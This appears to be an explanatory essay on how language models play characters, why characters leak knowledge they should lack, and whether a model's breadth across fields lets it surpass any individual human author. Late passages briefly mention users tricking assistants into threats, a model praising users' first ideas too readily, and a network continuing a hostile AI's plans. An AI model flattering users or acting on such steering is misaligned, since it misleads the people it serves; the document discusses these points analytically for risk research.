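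Novice roles are less predictable than the chemistry example implies, because models often play weak students too well, a problem that *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls "competence leakage". Researchers want weak-student characters for training teachers and testing tutoring software. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that teachers who tried them found them too attentive and too sophisticated in their language. Other studies found that they solved a different number of problems than real students did and made different mistakes.

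A model describes cars poorly when it plays a toddler but does algebra well when it plays a weak pupil, possibly because the toddler's manner is easier to imitate. The model only needs simple words about wheels and noises. To play a pupil who misunderstands fractions, it has to make one particular mistake consistently, although post-training has rewarded correct answers. Predicting the work of the pupil who never carries requires the same consistency, and a model that lacks it will tend to give the right answer or a random wrong one.

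### The assistant and the named figure

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes characters as simulated by a simulator, which consists of the base model, the program that draws tokens from it, and the interface around it. The simulator is in one sense far more powerful than any character, since the characters exist only through it, but in another sense much weaker, because a character, unlike the simulator, can play at being an agent that acts for itself.

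They also conclude that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down". When users trick an assistant into making threats, they have found another character, not the model's true voice, and a network trained on every sort of human behaviour can naturally produce such a character. Likewise, a researcher who asks "the model itself" what it knows is asking the assistant character. Zhang's test of whether models understood the Spanish sentence put them in the role of a translator, and Han and colleagues checked for stored facts by switching to a different character. Any such test shows only what one character will say, so it sets a lower limit on what the network has learned. Reading probabilities directly from a base model avoids some of this difficulty, though they also depend on who seems to be writing.

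When a model plays a named character like Harry, the text about his life, such as his birthday, friends and first day at school, makes it plausible for him to know some things and absurd for him to know others. The assistant has hardly any biography to limit it in this way. Developers reward it for correct and useful answers on every subject, so it can use tax law and then virology in the same reply and stay in character. It therefore has little reason to leave out anything the model knows, except what developers have taught it to withhold.

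This is a problem for most of the experiments above, because nearly all the models in them had been post-trained. A researcher who asks one to play Harry or a weak pupil gets a network with a strong tendency to act as the assistant, so a leak could come from the assistant's helpfulness. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same characters would test this, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

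### Two readings of a character's limits

On one reading, a character can do only what the training text makes plausible for such a speaker. This reading explains the results of Salewski and colleagues well. In text, mechanics describe cars more precisely than toddlers do, and the stereotype that men know more about cars affects the output even though the network has the same knowledge of cars throughout. The reading also fits the chess networks, which at a temperature of 1 play much like the people whose games they learned from.

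On the other reading, a role only slightly constrains a system that knows far more than the character does. This would explain why models correctly classify a fact as something a character can't know and then include it in the character's dialogue, why simulated pupils do unrealistically well at their work, and why telling an assistant that it is an expert makes so little difference.

The TimeChara results fit both readings. Fans and critics discuss Harry Potter with the whole series in mind, so a Harry who knows about Ginny may be what the training text makes plausible. Zhang suggests a similar explanation for the leaks from the prompt. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice, so models learn to continue scenes using information the characters lack. When Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author,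 they leaked almost as much (76 and 81 points) as when they played the character (82 and 87), which fits this explanation.

Leaks were also large for invented characters in invented communities, so familiarity with famous characters can't be the whole explanation. Nor are leaks simply good prediction of fiction, since adding a step that labels future events more than doubled GPT-4o's faithfulness score on those events. The step gave the model no new facts, but made it use its knowledge of the plot to limit what Harry said.

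A role seems to control a character's manner more reliably than its knowledge. GPT-4o failed 54% of the questions about the future but scored 6.26 out of 7 for matching the characters' personalities. Adding the step that prevented leaks lowered the personality score slightly, to 6.02, partly because the grader gave higher scores to characters who talked freely than to ones who said they didn't know. Roles can affect more than manner, though, since Vicuna's choice of multiple-choice answers also changed with the role.

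Playing a role can also take away knowledge that the character ought to have. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play people who had died and asked them about different years. The characters answered questions about years after their deaths, and the models were less accurate than they were without a role. Bai and colleagues found that the network did not reliably represent whether the person was dead in a given year, and that playing a role shifted its representation of time. A weak constraint would explain the answers about years after death, but the loss of accuracy means that the role does more than filter what the model would otherwise have said.

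For the assistant, the two readings lead to nearly the same prediction. Post-training makes it plausible that the assistant knows whatever the network knows, so it can use most of that knowledge whether plausibility sets the limit or the role is only a thin constraint. The predictions differ more when someone asks a model to play a great physicist of the past. If plausibility sets the limit, the character should reason with the physics of its day and make that physicist's mistakes. If the role is only a thin constraint, the character will speak in the physicist's manner but draw on everything published since, so it might be better at physics than the person it portrays, though less historically accurate.

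## Whether breadth alone takes a character past every author

An assistant that can use most of what its network has learned might be a specialist in far more fields than any person. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* considered it trivial that a system matching every expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any one of them, since experts specialise. This would hold even if the system gained nothing from combining the fields.

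The argument has five steps:

1. List the fields, and give each author a skill level in each one.
2. Suppose that no author exceeds a certain level in a field, and call it the specialist level.
3. Suppose that a character has the specialist level in every field.
4. In any field, an author is either at the specialist level, so the character matches them, or below it, so the character beats them.
5. Every author is below the specialist level somewhere, because nobody has time to master every field. The character is therefore better than each author at something and worse at nothing.

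None of the character's skills is superhuman, since in every field some author equals it.

The second step is the doubtful one, because the best people in a field are usually better than a typical specialist. In the example from the first section, the chemist scored 9 in chemistry and 3 in law and history, while the character scored 8 in all three. Which of them is better overall depends on how much each field counts. If chemistry has a share w of the total weight, the chemist's average is 9w + 3(1 − w), which exceeds 8 only when w is above 5/6. A character that scored 9 in all three would at least match the chemist under any weights.

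Someone who has a question about chemistry alone gains nothing from the character's knowledge of law. They can ask the chemist.

### Tasks that need several fields at once

Breadth matters more when a single task needs several fields. The botanist and the lawyer each used the right term 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. Suppose thieves break into a greenhouse and steal the tomatoes, and someone needs a report that is useless unless it calls the crime a burglary and the tomato a berry.

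A character that is right 90% of the time in both fields gets both terms right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The botanist alone succeeds 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, and so does the lawyer. If they write the report together and each chooses the term they know, they succeed 81% of the time. The same calculation works for more fields:

| Fields the task needs | Character | One specialist alone | Team with a specialist for each field |
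| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.9% | 73% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.09% | 66% |

The gap is this large partly because a report counts only if both terms are correct. If each correct term earned half the marks, the character would average 90% and either person 50%. Real people also do better outside their own field than these two, since they can look things up. If looking up tomatoes raised the lawyer's chance of getting the botany right from 10% to 60%, the lawyer would produce a correct report 54% of the time.

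But the character doesn't need a specialist's skill to beat a lone specialist. If it is right with probability p in each field, it succeeds p² of the time, which is more than the specialist's 9% when p is above 30%. To beat the lawyer who looks things up, it needs a p above 73%.

### How many people know several fields

An author who knew both botany and law would do as well as the character. Such people exist, but the number who qualify falls quickly as a task requires more fields. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a specialist in any given field, and knowing one field doesn't affect the chance of knowing another. Then 8 billion people include 8 million specialists in the first field, 8,000 who also know the second, and 8 who know the third as well. The expected number who also know a fourth is 0.008, so there is less than a 1% chance that such a person is alive.

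These figures apply when the task dictates the fields. If any four fields out of 100 count, many more people qualify: the same assumptions give about 29,000 people who are specialists in at least four, and about nine who are specialists in six. But there are 3.9 million ways to choose four fields out of 100, so for the great majority of those sets, nobody is a specialist in all four. A character with specialist knowledge of all 100 fields would cover every set.

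Someone with the ability and schooling to master one subject is more likely than average to master another, so talents are not independent. Suppose that only one person in ten can become a specialist, and that each of these people has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming one in any given field. Every field still has 8 million specialists, but more of them also specialize in another field.

| Given fields | Specialists in all of them, if talents are independent | If only one person in ten can specialise |
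| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 800 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.000008 | 0.08 |

In this example, the correlation only raises the number of fields that no one is likely to know together from four to five. Neighbouring subjects overlap much more, so plenty of people know both physics and mathematics. Limited time, however, makes broad knowledge rarer. If mastering a field took ten years, even the most talented person would spend a forty-year career mastering four fields and have no time left to use them. Jones thinks this pressure is making inventors narrower.

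The few people with the right knowledge must also come across the problem. Eight people scattered around the world may never hear of it, but anyone with access to the model can give it the problem.

### Compared with a team

The botanist and the lawyer together match the character, so breadth alone doesn't put a character ahead of a team with the same specialties. Which does better in practice depends on how much time and effort it takes people to work together and on whether a model can replace a colleague from another field.

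Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested something close to this at Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. (The working-paper version gives 776, the number who also completed the surveys.) The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which group each came from.

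| Group | Proposals | Average quality | Share in the top 10% of all proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no AI | 154 | baseline | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

The quality figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores of people working alone without AI were spread. A gain of 0.37 amounted to about 9.6%. One person with GPT-4 did about as well as two people without it, and the small lead over the pairs could easily be chance.

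The content of the proposals is more relevant to breadth. Without AI, researchers who worked alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the judges did not rate technical ideas significantly higher or lower than commercial ones. GPT-4 seems to have given each person some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed.

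The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the model's breadth. GPT-4 also made the proposals more than twice as long, and it seems to have helped even pairs who already had both specialties, who scored 0.15 higher with AI than without. Dell'Acqua and colleagues infer that about 40% of the lone workers' gain came from help that a pair would also have benefited from, and the other 60% from replacing a colleague. They call this split indicative, and it is very rough because the 0.15 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. No group consisted of the model alone, so the results apply to specialists using a model, not to a character working unaided. Procter & Gamble also made gifts to Harvard Business School, where some of the researchers work, and had employed one of them as a consultant. The researchers say they kept their independence.

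Real teams also have problems that the 81% leaves out. Executives at the company told the researchers that people struggled to find time to meet, and that cultural differences between the departments could lower the quality of the work. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, probably because one member dominated. If either the botanist or the lawyer decided both terms in a quarter of their reports, their success rate would fall to ¾ × 81% + ¼ × 9% = 63%. Larger teams have more to coordinate, since ten specialists form 45 pairs who may need to explain something to each other. A character with all ten specialties avoids this, but it still has to bring the right facts together, which models often fail to do unless the question leads them to it.

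People working together have an advantage in judgement. In the experiment, everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and groups with AI did so about 37% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model may have praised people's first ideas too readily, whereas a colleague would have objected. Only the pairs with AI produced significantly more top proposals than people working alone without it. A character that outdoes every author may therefore still do worse than several people using the same model.

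### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed several ways to define an intellect that surpasses people, and a broad character doesn't fit any of them neatly. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he reserved the word "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A character at the specialist level is no smarter than the best person in any field, so it falls short. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than one person at some things. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. People can talk to a broad character, so the lack of conversation doesn't rule it out.

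*Superintelligence 5*, by the organiser of an online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One form, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A character could have breadth without speed, knowing every field but answering slowly. Speed could produce breadth, though, because a mind that worked a thousand times faster would have time to study every field.

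EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outstrip any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A broad character resembles a group in what it can cover, but all its knowledge is in one network, and matching a team of four specialists is far from vastly outstripping every existing system. The reading group's organiser also doubts that varied knowledge should count as an advantage of groups in general, since a single fast system could take different approaches at different times.

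Breadth is closer to collective superintelligence than to quality superintelligence, though at the scale of a small team and without the members' need to communicate. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't in practice, without necessarily being better at the things people can do. A task that requires one mind to know four distant fields seems to fit this wording, but Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a certain mental capacity with people who lack it. Adding more chimpanzees doesn't produce a theory of gravity, whereas four specialists can often replace a missing polymath.

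People disagree about how much saving that effort would help. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, because scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues publish. If he is right, a system that had read and could use all of it would remove a serious obstacle. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said that each of his publishable experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. Breadth would help less with that difficulty, which lies within one field. Another participant pointed out that the counts of discoveries are consistent with both explanations.

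### Libraries and co-written texts

The argument is about levels of performance, and a library can't write the greenhouse report, so it isn't superhuman even though it also contains more than any author knows. Someone has to find the right books, understand them and apply them. On GPQA, even skilled people with web access did much worse on questions outside their own field than specialists in those fields did.

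The objection is stronger when a model can't recall what it has stored, as often happens if it answers without written reasoning. To that extent, the model is like a library with a poor catalogue. A character's breadth depends on the questions it can answer and the tasks it can complete, so what the network has read is not enough to establish it.

Encyclopedias and co-written papers raise a different problem because many people wrote them. A character as broad as an encyclopedia doesn't exceed the group that produced it, which agrees with the comparison between the character and a team. The claim is only that the character exceeds each individual author.

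Groups of authors have covered relatively few combinations of fields, though. A co-written paper exists only where the right specialists met and had a reason to write, and a hundred fields make 161,700 possible sets of three. An encyclopedia covers all hundred fields, but mostly in separate articles, so few articles about tomatoes, for example, discuss theft. A user can ask a character about any set of fields without first bringing the specialists together.

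### A writer the training text never contained

If nobody has ever specialized in every field a task needs, the most plausible writer of the text may be a person with ordinary gaps in their knowledge, and a model that predicts this writer may reproduce those gaps.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the botanist and the lawyer having written the greenhouse report, and draws each term from its probabilities. It gets both terms right only 9% of the time, the same as either author, although the network has learned both fields. At a temperature near zero, it almost never gets both right, because writing "berry" makes a botanist's mistake about law more likely than the correct legal term. It reaches 81% only if it writes as someone who knows both subjects.

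In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of what would appear in the world's text, and study what people can get from it by choosing the text it continues. They argue that if the model is predicting text from the present, and nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, it will predict a lesser performance even if it is capable of a superhuman one. In one example, GPT-3.5 continued the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" by saying that there was no single solution. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation that works on the problem, it wrote an introduction that promised a solution. They caution that this doesn't show whether the second text was the model's best attempt.

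The text so far can make a broader writer plausible. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a writer who is right 90% of the time in both botany and law, and splits the rest between the botanist and the lawyer. Each time the text uses one correct term from each field, the odds in favour of the broad writer rise by a factor of 0.81 / 0.09 = 9. The broad writer's probability is 42% after three such pairs and 87% after four. This works only if the model gives such a writer some probability at the start. An exact average of the two authors gives it none, so the model would have to generalise from people who know other pairs of fields.

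A prompt can also present the text as the work of a group. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompting could safely get a model to do anything a conceivable person or group could do. A report by a botanist and a lawyer is plausible, and co-written papers show a model what such reports look like. The group-written text in the training data therefore weakens this objection, though it also limits the claim that the character exceeds its authors.

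Plausibility also changes over time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that great human players must have played an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990, while one from 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. A reader who now finds specialist answers on every subject in one conversation will likewise suspect an AI system, and a model trained on recent text can learn to expect one. Hubinger and colleagues found an early sign of this when GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". A model that expects an AI writer has no reason to imitate a human specialist's ignorance of other fields, though it may add errors it has learned to expect from AI systems.

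For assistants, post-training probably matters more than any of this, because developers reward correct answers in every field. Hubinger and colleagues treat this training as another way of specifying which text to predict, though they are unsure whether the resulting model is still best described as a predictor. The objection therefore applies mainly to base models and to characters based on particular people.

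### The missing evidence for specialist level

The argument's weakest assumption is that the character matches specialists in every field. Nobody has shown this for any model. The hardest exams lack a proper comparison with specialists, and models score much lower on realistic professional tasks.

Weakness in one field can make a character fail a task that needs several fields. A character that is right 90% of the time in three fields and 20% in a fourth succeeds 0.9³ × 0.2 = 15% of the time, while a team of four specialists, each right 90% of the time in their own field, succeeds 66% of the time. The character still does far better than one specialist alone. But models often give wrong answers confidently, so a user who isn't a specialist in the fourth field won't know which part to check.

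So the argument is much safer for individual authors than for teams. A character with moderate skill in every field a task needs can beat any author who lacks skill in one of them. To match a team, it needs to be about as good as each member, and even then it can't do the parts of the work that depend on manual work or unwritten experience.

### What this means for AI risk

Nardo wrote *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* after a conversation about the risks of language models, in which the other person suggested that human writing would limit them to human intelligence. Even if that limit held for every individual skill, a character with enough breadth could be more dangerous than a clever person, because it could do things that no individual can. Someone planning harm could also consult it instead of recruiting specialists, who might refuse or report the plan.

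This supports the premise, used in arguments about AI risk, that models can become more capable than the people who wrote their training text. It doesn't show that a model could defeat governments or companies, which employ many specialists and can use models themselves.

Whether a broad character would try to cause harm is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues think people can steer a predictor towards very different targets. The same network might continue the notes of a careful human researcher or the plans of a hostile AI, and could draw on its knowledge of a hundred fields for either.
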